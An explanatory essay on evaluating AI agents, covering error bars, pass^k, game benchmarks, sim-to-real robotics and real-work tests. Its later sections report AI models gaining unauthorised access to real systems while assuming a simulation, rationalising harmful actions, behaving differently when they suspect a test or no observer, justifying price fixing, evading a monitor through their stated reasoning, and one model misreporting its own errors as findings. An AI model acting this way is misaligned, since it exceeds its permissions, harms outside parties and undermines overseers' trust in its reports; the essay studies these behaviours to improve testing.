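The *standard error* estimates how much a score would typically vary if the tester drew a fresh set of instances from the same source. When every episode either succeeds or fails, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of instances. This gives 6.0 points for Claude and 6.8 for GPT-4. For independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(6.0² + 6.8²), or about 9 points, more than Claude's 7.5-point lead. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of that lead, from a 10-point lead for GPT-4 to a 25-point lead for Claude.

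*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a paired comparison when two models have been tested on the same instances. The difference *d* on each instance is 1 here if only Claude succeeded, −1 if only GPT-4 did, and 0 if they had the same result. The standard error of the average difference is √(Var(*d*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of instances. If both models struggle with the same grids, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

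Pairing the two models' results grid by grid usually reduces the standard error of their difference, but it couldn't settle this comparison. At best, Claude succeeded on every grid that GPT-4 got right and on three others. The standard error then falls to 4.2 points, but if two equally able models differed on only three grids, one of them would win all three a quarter of the time. At worst, the models never failed the same grid, and the standard error rises to 10.4 points.

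Chalamalasetti and colleagues concede that they used few instances, and explain that they wanted to limit the cost. A tester can calculate in advance how many a comparison needs. With independent samples, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ requires about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / δ²

instances per model. For success rates of 82.5% and 75%, that is about 460.

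These formulas rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that with fewer than a few hundred items the error bars are usually far too small. In one extreme case, Vicuna-13B completed only three episodes of Taboo and won each on the first guess. The formula gives this perfect score a standard error of zero, although three episodes are too few to show that the model always wins on its first guess. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones. A simple Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, puts Vicuna's rate of first-guess wins between about 40% and 99%.

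Error bars are also too small when instances are related. Miller's example is MGSM, a set of maths questions translated into several languages. Treating each question and its translations as one cluster raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The same correction applies to dialogue games translated into 30 languages, and to repeated runs of one instance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small.

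Clembench's overall score multiplies average completion by average quality, so its standard error has no simple formula. A tester can instead use the bootstrap, which means drawing instances at random with replacement from each game, recalculating the overall score, and repeating this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. All runs of an instance should stay together. When two agents are compared, both should get the same draws so that the comparison remains paired.

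### Repeated runs and new instances

Playing each instance several times reduces one source of error, the randomness of individual episodes. Miller's formula for the variance of the average score is

(Var(*x*) + E[σ²]/*K*) / *n*

where *x* is the agent's true success rate on an instance, E[σ²] is the average variance between repeated plays of the same instance, and *K* is the number of plays. Repetition shrinks only the second term. Suppose an agent's success rates on different instances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

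| Test | Episodes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 instances, one play each | 40 | 7.9 |
| 40 instances, four plays each | 160 | 5.6 |
| 160 instances, one play each | 160 | 4.0 |
| 40 instances, unlimited plays | Unlimited | 4.6 |

Adding new instances is therefore better than repeating old ones whenever a program can generate them, as it can for many dialogue games. Repetition makes more sense for a test like τ-bench, whose designers had to check every task by hand, or when the tester only wants to know how an agent does on one fixed set of tasks.

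In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 configurations of three coding models ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of a configuration differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. A developer who ran the test once before and once after a change that had no effect could easily have reported an improvement of two or three points. Scores vary further when the test includes conversation with a partner, because the partner's wording also changes between runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists ambiguous instructions, tool errors and timeouts among the causes of variation.

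A model's temperature controls how freely it varies its choice of words. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs varied about as much when they set it to zero, because the software and hardware that run a model introduce small differences of their own. The lower temperature also changed what they were measuring. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero. Miller adds that at temperature zero, an agent may always win an instance it would normally win 60% of the time, and always lose an instance it would normally win 40% of the time. Repeating the runs can't average out the resulting variation between instances, as it could the variation between runs.

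*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measures the reliability of a single run with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in single-run scores that comes from real differences between the systems tested. If this share is *r*, the average of *m* runs has a reliability of *mr*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), so when *r* is 0.5, averaging four runs raises the reliability to 0.8. But *r*, like a rank correlation, comes out high when the tester mixes very strong and very weak systems. A null test avoids this problem by running one agent twice, treating the two sets of results as if they came from different agents, and measuring the "difference" between them.

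### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. Suppose a test has two tasks, a flight change and a refund, and two agents each succeed in half their episodes. The first agent always gets the flight change right and the refund wrong, while the second has an even chance at both. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* tries at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. The first agent averages 0.5 on both pass@2 and pass^2, while the second averages 0.75 on pass@2 and 0.25 on pass^2.

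Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. To estimate the two measures, a tester runs each task *n* times, counts the successes *c*, and averages these quantities over all the tasks:

pass@k: 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k: C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and it is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four tries at a task, and *k* = 2. The four tries form six possible pairs. Since only one try failed, every pair contains a success, and pass@2 is 1 − 0/6 = 1. Three of the six pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/6 = 0.5.

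Squaring the observed success rate instead would give 0.75² ≈ 0.56, but this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average. For an agent with a true success rate of 50%, the true pass^2 is 0.25, while the shortcut averages 0.31 over many sets of four tries.

The right measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. If they can, as when a programmer has reliable tests for a piece of code, pass@k is suitable because it counts a task as solved when at least one of k attempts succeeds. Customer service calls for pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, because a wrongly cancelled booking has already affected the customer. The choice greatly changes the score of DeepSWE-preview, which in one set-up solved 34.4% of the programming tasks on a single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% in all five.

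pass^k is easy to misread. GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks on one try but succeeded in all eight tries on fewer than 25%. This doesn't mean it has nearly a one-in-four chance of serving the next eight customers correctly. Eight different customers bring different requests, so the chance would be about 0.61⁸, or 2%. The figure for repeated tries is higher because GPT-4o solves some of the tasks almost every time.

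*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to measuring consistency, partly because its long dialogues show how errors build up. However, the simulated user also behaves differently in each run, so some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated user rather than the agent.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these tests to Southeast Asian languages, separates consistency from ability by dividing pass^3 (the chance of passing a task on all three tries) by the single-try success rate. The ratio is 1 if the agent always succeeds at the tasks it can do. It can mislead when an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. The agent that did nothing in τ-bench passed the same few tasks every time, so its ratio would be 1.

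### What correlates with success at games

A precise score can still reflect an ability other than the one the test is meant to measure. Momentè and colleagues (2025) compared eight models and found that working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly with scores on the games but not with scores on the question-answering tests.

That contrast is fragile because it rests on only eight models, which form 28 pairs. If there are no ties, Kendall's τ is significant at the 5% level when 23 pairs are in the same order on both tests (τ = 0.64) but not when 22 are (τ = 0.57). Working memory correlated significantly with the private/shared game (τ = 0.62; ties shift the threshold slightly) but not with MMLU, one of the two question-answering tests (τ = 0.50). Reversing the order of one or two pairs could close that gap. To conclude that working memory matters more for games, the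 researchers would have to test the difference between the two correlations.

The models aren't fully independent cases either, since they come from only four families. The detailed results also contain 84 correlations, one for each pairing of the five games and the two question-answering tests with the 11 ability tests and a test of instruction-following. If none of these measures were related, about four correlations would still be significant by chance.

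Some individual results are hard to reconcile with the abilities the games are supposed to require. The private/shared game requires a model to judge what its partner knows, so it should correlate with a test of theory of mind, the understanding that other people have their own knowledge and beliefs. But the correlation was only 0.33 and not significant, while Wordle with a critic correlated at 0.69 with the same test. The private/shared game's strongest correlation, at 0.98, was with a test in which the model rates the emotions of a character in a short dialogue.

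The format of the tests may explain part of the pattern. Pragmatics, the ability to work out what people mean beyond what they literally say, ought to matter a great deal in conversation, but the test for it was multiple-choice and correlated at 0.93 with MMLU, which is also multiple-choice. The working memory test ran over several turns, like a game. Instruction-following correlated significantly with all five games (0.62 to 0.76), which makes sense because the game scores took completion into account.

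The measure of working memory was also narrow. The models saw a series of letters and had to say whether each one matched the letter three places earlier. This is hard for people because they have to keep the letters in mind, but a language model still has the earlier letters in its input. In most of the study, the models had to answer without reasoning step by step. Current agents often reason before they act, which could change their scores on the ability tests and the games by different amounts.

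The games also separated the models more strongly than the question-answering tests did, but a test of some other ability, such as spelling, might have done so too. Small samples also widen the spread of scores. Two equally good models that each play 40 reference games will differ by about 7 points on average by chance, whereas MMLU scores have much less of this noise because the test has thousands of questions.

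### What training on games changes

Training is a stronger check than correlation on which abilities a score reflects, because the researcher changes one thing about a model and sees what else changes. In *Playpen*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on seven clembench games, then tested it on new instances of those games and on other games.

Researchers compared several training methods. In imitation learning, the model learned to reproduce successful transcripts, mostly from other models. In another version, it then learned from pairs of good and bad moves. In reinforcement learning, the model played each instance eight times, and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) reinforced the play-throughs that scored better than the others in their group.

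| Training | Practised games, new instances | Unseen games | Instruction-following test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 76.9 |
| Imitation | 40.1 | 22.5 | 67.3 |
| Imitation, then pairs of moves | 33.3 | 21.0 | 70.8 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | 76.7 |

Imitation doubled the score on the practised games but slightly lowered it on the unseen ones. GRPO raised the score less on the practised games but added 9.3 points on the unseen ones, and it barely reduced the model's ability to follow other instructions. Horst and colleagues suggest that a model which only copies transcripts picks up the formats of particular games, while one that plays the games itself learns to follow instructions more generally.

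The details fit this explanation fairly well. With GRPO, completion on the unseen games rose from 55% to 67%, which by itself would have added about six of the nine points. So a good part of what transferred was the ability to follow the rules. The unseen games also came from clembench, where a Game Master enforces similar rules about labels and format, so they are a fairly easy test of transfer.

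Model size also matters. When Horst and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama by imitation, its score on unseen games rose by seven points. They lacked the resources to try GRPO on that model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that imitation in general fails to carry over to unseen games, or that reinforcement learning would still work better in a large model.

These experiments also bear on the correlations with mental abilities. If better play depended on better reasoning or social understanding, training that improved play should probably have raised scores on tests of those abilities too. But GRPO raised the 8B model's average on three reasoning tests by only 0.2 points and its average on the social and emotional tests by 0.4. (Horst and colleagues didn't run the working memory test.)

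Li trained a small model for the LM Playschool Challenge. Its score on the public games rose from 10.7 to 38.9, while its scores fell from 64.8 to 56.4 on the emotional intelligence test and from 68.5 to 51.9 on instruction-following. When Momentè and colleagues compared different models, both abilities had correlated with game scores. But a model can get much better at the games without getting better at either test, so we can't tell from the correlations what produced a particular improvement.

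Changes in a model's weights don't show which abilities a score reflects. Momentè and colleagues (2026) compared how training on different game roles altered a model's weights. The two Taboo roles changed the weights in similar ways, yet training on either made the model worse at the other. Training on games about grids and layouts appeared to transfer best, even to word games. The researchers also checked that the most useful sets of training games beat 1,000 random sets, but this was bound to happen because they had chosen those sets for having the highest scores on the same data. Testing the sets on new instances would be a fairer check.

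### Reading a score after practice

Huq and Madhyastha (2026), in *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, trained Qwen3.5-2B for the same challenge in stages. Imitating whole successful transcripts mainly taught the model to finish games, raising completion from 29% to 86% and quality from 42 to 53. They then split the transcripts into single moves and gave more weight to short, clean ones, which raised quality to 64 and left completion almost unchanged. In the final version, a larger model also graded some of the examples and supplied typical mistakes for the small model to correct, and quality reached 69. Each version was trained only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

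The final model scored 57.1 on the public validation set, which the researchers had used to choose between versions, and 46.7 on the public games in the official evaluation. The untrained model's score also fell by 18%, from 13.1 to 10.7, so the final model's drop may be due to harder games in the official evaluation rather than to the researchers having fitted the model to the validation set.

On hidden tests, the improvement was much larger for familiar games than for new ones. In *LM Playschool*, its call for entries, the Association for Computational Linguistics had asked for communicative skill in *unseen* games without the loss of other abilities. Li reports the official results for all the entries, and most fell far short of that aim.

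| Model | Familiar games, hidden instances | Unfamiliar games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, untrained | 13.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained by Huq and Madhyastha | 46.3 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, best entry on familiar games | 50.8 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 41.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, best entry on familiar games | 59.2 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 64.3 | 43.5 |

Both trained 2B models beat the untrained 9B model on familiar games but fell far behind it on unfamiliar ones. All the instances were new, so memorised answers can't explain the reversal. The small models had learned skills that work in particular games, and someone who looked only at the familiar games would have concluded that they were the better conversational agents.

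All four entries based on the 2B model improved on the unfamiliar games, and all seven based on larger models got worse, by between 1.4 and 13.5 points. The smallest of these losses could be due to chance. The pattern may also have arisen because the untrained 2B model could hardly play the unfamiliar games, so its score had little room to fall.

Anyone who uses game scores as a sign of a more general ability should say which games the agent has practised, and report both its scores on games it hasn't practised and the same model's scores before training.

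For closed models, this information is often missing. Clembench's rules and many of its transcripts are public, so a developer may have trained on them deliberately or collected them along with other text from the web. GPT-5.4's score of 91.8 in English shows that it plays these 14 games very well, but outsiders can't tell how much of that skill comes from training on them. They can get a better idea by writing a new game, keeping it private until the test, and checking whether models that score about the same on the public games also score about the same on the new one.

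## Testing whether results hold in open environments

A private new game can show whether an agent's skill extends beyond the games it has practised, but it is still a game with rules and an ending. The household robot would work in an *open environment*, a setting whose users, requests and events the test designer did not fix in advance. Haugeland compared the blocks world to a paper plane, in effect predicting that success with toy blocks would not carry over to a real playroom. Testers can check such a prediction, but they first have to decide exactly what should carry over.

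### Rates, rankings and kinds of failure

The claim that a result "holds in the real world" can mean that agents succeed as often as they did in the test, that the better agent is still better, or that agents still fail for the same reasons. One of these can be true while another is false. In a hypothetical example, a furniture shop tests three agents with simulated customers and then gives each a share of its real requests.

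| Agent | Success in the test (%) | Success in the shop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 62 |
| B | 80 | 55 |
| C | 70 | 41 |

The agents rank the same in the shop as in the test, so the shop was right to choose agent A, but agent A's success rate is much lower. If the shop receives 1,000 requests a day and its staff take over the failures, they will handle 380 a day instead of the 100 they expected. The correlation between the two columns is still 0.98, because a correlation hardly changes when every agent's success rate falls by about the same amount.

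Testing whether the success rate carries over requires only one agent but many real episodes, with easy and hard requests in the same proportions as customers make them. Testing whether the ranking carries over requires several agents in both settings, including some of similar strength. *SimFoundry* (2026), which presents a system for generating simulated scenes for robots, points out that correlation doesn't directly measure whether a ranking is preserved, so it adds the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each agent, this measure takes the largest real difference in score between it and any agent that the simulation ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all agents. Swapping two agents of nearly equal strength therefore adds little to the violation. If the shop's test had swapped A and B, the violation would be (7 + 7 + 0)/3, or about 4.7 points. A complete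 reversal would give (21 + 14 + 21)/3, or about 18.7.

To support a claim about kinds of failure, the tester has to record why episodes failed, using the same categories in both settings. Suppose agent A fails in the test mostly by picking the wrong product, but in the shop mostly when customers change their minds. The shop would have chosen the right agent, but its developers would be working on a fault that isn't the main cause of failures in the shop.

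### Replacing one simulated part with the real one

The most informative comparison keeps the agent and tasks the same and replaces one simulated part with its real counterpart. If the score then changes by more than chance would explain, the replaced part is the likely cause. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did this by replacing the simulated customers in τ-bench with people. DeepMind's comparison of replayed scenes with live play, which gave the correlation of 0.81, was less controlled because the people in the live games also made up their own instructions.

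Robotics provides some of the clearest cases because engineers can build a simulated copy of a real room. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory in 3D and ran nine navigation agents both in the scanned copy and on a small robot in the real laboratory. Changing one line of code switched an agent between the simulation and the robot. The task involved no language. The agent received the direction and distance of a goal and had to stop within 20 centimetres of it.

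With the simulator set up as in a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Much of the problem was that a simulated robot slid along any wall it hit. Agents had learned in training to cut corners this way, but the real robot stopped when it hit a wall. The researchers then looked for simulator settings that better predicted the real results, and a few simple changes raised the correlation to 0.844. On a score that also rewards short routes, the simulator ranked five of 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order, down from nine. Because the researchers chose the settings to fit these results, testing new agents would be a fairer check of the improvement.

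Kadian and colleagues argue that a simulator doesn't have to copy reality perfectly, and that researchers should judge it mainly by whether the method that does better in simulation also does better in reality. They also warn against using their laboratory to measure how well robots navigate. The room was real, but the researchers had placed its obstacles, so it was hardly an open environment. A robot's success rate there is a poor guide to how well it would navigate people's homes.

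*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) adds evidence from other tasks, such as opening a drawer. Simulated results predicted real ones better once the researchers matched the conditions, for example by giving the agents as many demonstrations in simulation as in reality.

In software environments, the simulated part may be a language model that predicts what each action will do. Li and colleagues cite a study in which such predictions were about 99% accurate for single steps in structured text worlds. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 40% of 50-step episodes would contain at least one error. A tester also needs to know whether the simulated world stays consistent over many steps, and whether agents behave in it as they would in the real one.

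### Robots that follow instructions

Researchers now run similar comparisons with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Several recent studies report high correlations, but they compare different things and so support different claims.

*MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated results for picking up objects with 752 real episodes from RoboArena, a separate evaluation on real robots. The linear correlation was 0.96 and the rank correlation 0.98, which is good evidence that the ranking of models carries over to real robots for this task. The result is less certain for opening and closing things, which had fewer real episodes. The models also did better in simulation when instructions used phrases that were common in a large set of robot training data, so a score obtained with one phrasing may not hold for users who word requests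 differently.

*WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates, with most points close to the line where the two are equal. This suggests that the rates themselves roughly carried over, in addition to the rankings. But the study covered only three tasks, and it tested each of four agents at several levels of difficulty, so some of the correlation may reflect that harder conditions lower success rates both in simulation and in reality.

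*X2Real* (2026) compared one model's simulated and real success rates across tasks. The correlation was 0.96 for general manipulation tasks and 0.74 across all tasks, and the paper concludes that the simulation is adequate for evaluating real robots. The correlations support a claim about which tasks are hard for this model, but results from one model can't show whether the simulation would rank two models correctly. Similar success rates also don't show that the model behaves the same way in both settings. It put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but did so "in different ways".

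*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is the most useful of these studies for separating the claims. It compared five models on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on a real robot. The researchers changed the appearance of the scene, the wording of the instruction or the layout of the objects, or replaced the objects with ones the models hadn't seen.

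To compare the kinds of failure, they calculated how much each change hurt each model. If *S* is the success rate under a particular change, and *S*max and *S*min are the model's best and worst rates under any of the changes, the score is

(*S*max − *S*)/(*S*max − *S*min)

Each model's scores range from 0 for the least harmful change to 1 for the most harmful. If a model succeeded 70% of the time under the least harmful change, 30% under the most harmful and 60% with reworded instructions, it would score (70 − 60)/(70 − 30) = 0.25 for rewording. The table shows the average scores over the five models.

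| Change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Wording | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Layout | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| New objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Not tested |
| Average rank correlation with the real robot | – | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

REALM, the simulator that ranked models most accurately on average, also came closest to the real pattern of failures. But a simulator could rank models accurately and still get the pattern of failures wrong. When the researchers reworded the instructions, VLA-Arena ranked all five models in the same order as the real-robot tests, yet a developer who used it to find weaknesses would have worked on layout and largely ignored new objects, which caused the most trouble in reality. VLA-Arena's rankings were also reliable only under some conditions, and its rank correlation was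 zero when the appearance of the scene changed.

The real ranking is also uncertain. Each model made five real attempts per task, for a total of only 45 under each change, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. With only five models, a random ordering would match or exceed REALM's rank correlation of 0.6 for reworded instructions about 17% of the time.

The researchers also replaced a banana in one REALM task with five other objects, including a carrot and a hot dog. The success rates changed, but the models' ranking stayed the same each time, much as it did in the furniture shop. In another experiment, they gave the models a little practice in REALM before the test, and the average rank correlation with real-world results rose from 0.70 to 0.875. The rise would make sense if the simulator's unfamiliar look had caused some of the earlier failures. But the researchers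 warn that too much practice can make a model fit fixed routines and hide how badly it copes with change.

All these robots carry out instructions, but none of the studies tests whether a robot asks for clarification, such as which drawer the user means. Showing that a robot's ability to grasp a carrot carries over from simulation to reality gives little evidence about whether its ability to ask for clarification would too.

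### A benchmark tie and a gap in real work

In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Hong graded the output by hand against the standard for employees, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, also notes this near tie.

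An earlier round, published in October, had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the grading criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that work with this score still fails the task, because Epoch would reject or revise it if an employee submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little space to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then wrongly reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, though most of its individual steps may have been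 fine.

The October round also shows that gaps on the index poorly predict gaps in this work. GPT-6 Astra then led Claude Fable 5.1 by 169 to 166 on the index, but both averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks.

The reliability of the 17-point gap between the two models depends on the number of tasks. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. Allowing for the small sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 34 points. The tasks also come from a single organisation, whose staff set the standard and did the grading, so another employer might rank the two models differently.

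No model met the standard on any task, but the way the tasks were selected makes this finding less striking. Before the October results, the researchers had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If they remove every task that a model masters, only tasks that models fail will remain.

Epoch's work also differs from the benchmarks in too many ways to show what caused the gap. Its tasks are longer and more open, the models have to gather context, and people judge the results. A follow-up that changed only one feature would be more informative. A good choice would be to let the models ask a colleague questions, which a real employee can do but the test didn't allow.

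### Misjudging whether the situation is real

A test can also fail to predict behaviour because the agent is wrong about what environment it is in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

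Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. Booking a ticket to the wrong Frankfurt is the same kind of mistake, but the consequences here were much worse. An internal research model investigated whether the internet was real, decided that it was a complete replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence to the contrary.

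To test whether Mythos 5 had simply lacked good evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same observations one at a time, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Anthropic also re-ran the model from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The problem was therefore more than a failure to understand the situation. Anthropic attributes it partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and partly to recklessness.

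Anthropic found no single root cause but suggests that training may have contributed. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

Success rates from ordinary tests were very unlikely to reveal this failure. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. But when it recreated similar conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The failure was rare because the conditions that led to it were rare. Anthropic's earlier tests had never combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution.

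### Why an agent may behave differently in a test

The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time in the recreated exercise. Each time, they had first stated correctly that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

The difficulty is a general one. If an agent's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is in a test, its score depends on how often it thinks so. Let *q* be the share of episodes that the agent takes for a test, *g* its rate of good behaviour in those episodes, and *h* its rate in all others. The overall rate is

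*qg* + (1 − *q*)*h*

Suppose an agent asks for confirmation before cancelling an order 98% of the time when it suspects a test and 80% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in three-quarters of test episodes, it asks in 93.5% of them. In real use, where it suspects a test only 5% of the time, it asks in about 81% of cases.

An agent may behave differently in tests without planning to deceive anyone, because it learned different habits in training environments that look like tests. An agent that recognises a test may take more care because someone is grading it, or less because it thinks no real customers can get hurt. Anthropic saw signs that both observation and unreal stakes influence behaviour. Some models had excused reckless behaviour in training because the website was fake, while Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer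 would see its answers.

Developers also report tests of their models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 still sometimes show biased reasoning, though much less than older models. In an earlier finding, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. These results show that models can reason their way around a rule in a test, but not how often models recognise tests or how much better or worse they behave when they do.

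A simulated user's messages can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Anthropic mentions messages that were supposed to come from humans but read like the language model output they were. The long, polite messages that GPT-4o wrote as a customer in τ-bench might have the same effect. A tester can measure the influence of such clues by running the same tasks with and without them, for instance by replacing the simulated customer's messages with ones people wrote.

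What an agent says it believes is weaker evidence. In July, Anthropic concluded from its models' statements that they had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. It later decided that it shouldn't have made such a strong claim on that basis. An agent's explanations can also mislead an automatic judge. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about half when it saw only the actions, their results and the messages to the model. A tester who uses a language model as a judge should therefore try hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge.

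### From the test to a limited trial

Before the furniture shop lets an agent deal with all its customers, its testers can list everything the test kept fixed, including things nobody chose deliberately, such as the patience of the simulated customers. The testers can then change one item at a time while keeping the agent and the tasks the same.

| Fixed in the test | Change | What a drop in success would suggest |
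|---|---|---|
| A language model plays the customer | People play the same customers | The agent relied on the simulator's habits |
| Each request has one wording | Use the phrasing of real messages | The agent depends on familiar wording |
| The tools always work | Make some searches fail or return old prices | The agent doesn't notice problems or work around them |
| Every request has a permitted solution | Add requests that the rules make impossible | The agent breaks rules when it should stop |
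| The orders have obvious test names | Give them realistic names | The agent behaves better when it recognises a test |

Changing one condition at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, but two changes that are harmless alone can cause a failure together. An agent may handle either an outdated price or an impatient customer, but fail when it meets both because it stops checking prices when a customer is in a hurry. Testers can't try every combination, so they should start with those that customers are most likely to produce and those that could do the most damage.

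The next step is a limited trial with real customers. The shop should assign requests to the agent at random, because the agent would look too good if the trial included only volunteers or simple questions. The agent should need staff approval for refunds and other actions that are hard to reverse. Beforehand, the testers should write down the success rate they expect, how they expect the agents to rank if they are testing several, and which reasons for failure they expect to be most common. Afterwards, someone who hasn't seen these predictions should sort the failures into categories, adding a new one whenever a failure doesn't fit.

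Suppose the testers predicted from the test results that the agent would succeed with 75% of requests, and that nearly all its failures would involve the wrong product or a misread policy. In a trial of 200 requests, the agent succeeds with 150. Of the 50 failures, 15 involve the wrong product and 10 a misread policy. In the other 25, the customer refers to an earlier phone call that the agent has no record of. The success rate matches the prediction, but half the failures are of a kind that couldn't occur in the test, where every customer was new. The testers can now add customers with a history to the test and check whether the agent asks what they discussed on the phone.

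Rare failures need more caution. If an agent makes no wrong refunds in *n* independent requests, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is about 3/*n*, or 1.5% for 200 requests. At 1,000 requests a day, that could still mean 15 wrong refunds, so staff should keep approving refunds until the agent has handled far more requests without a mistake.
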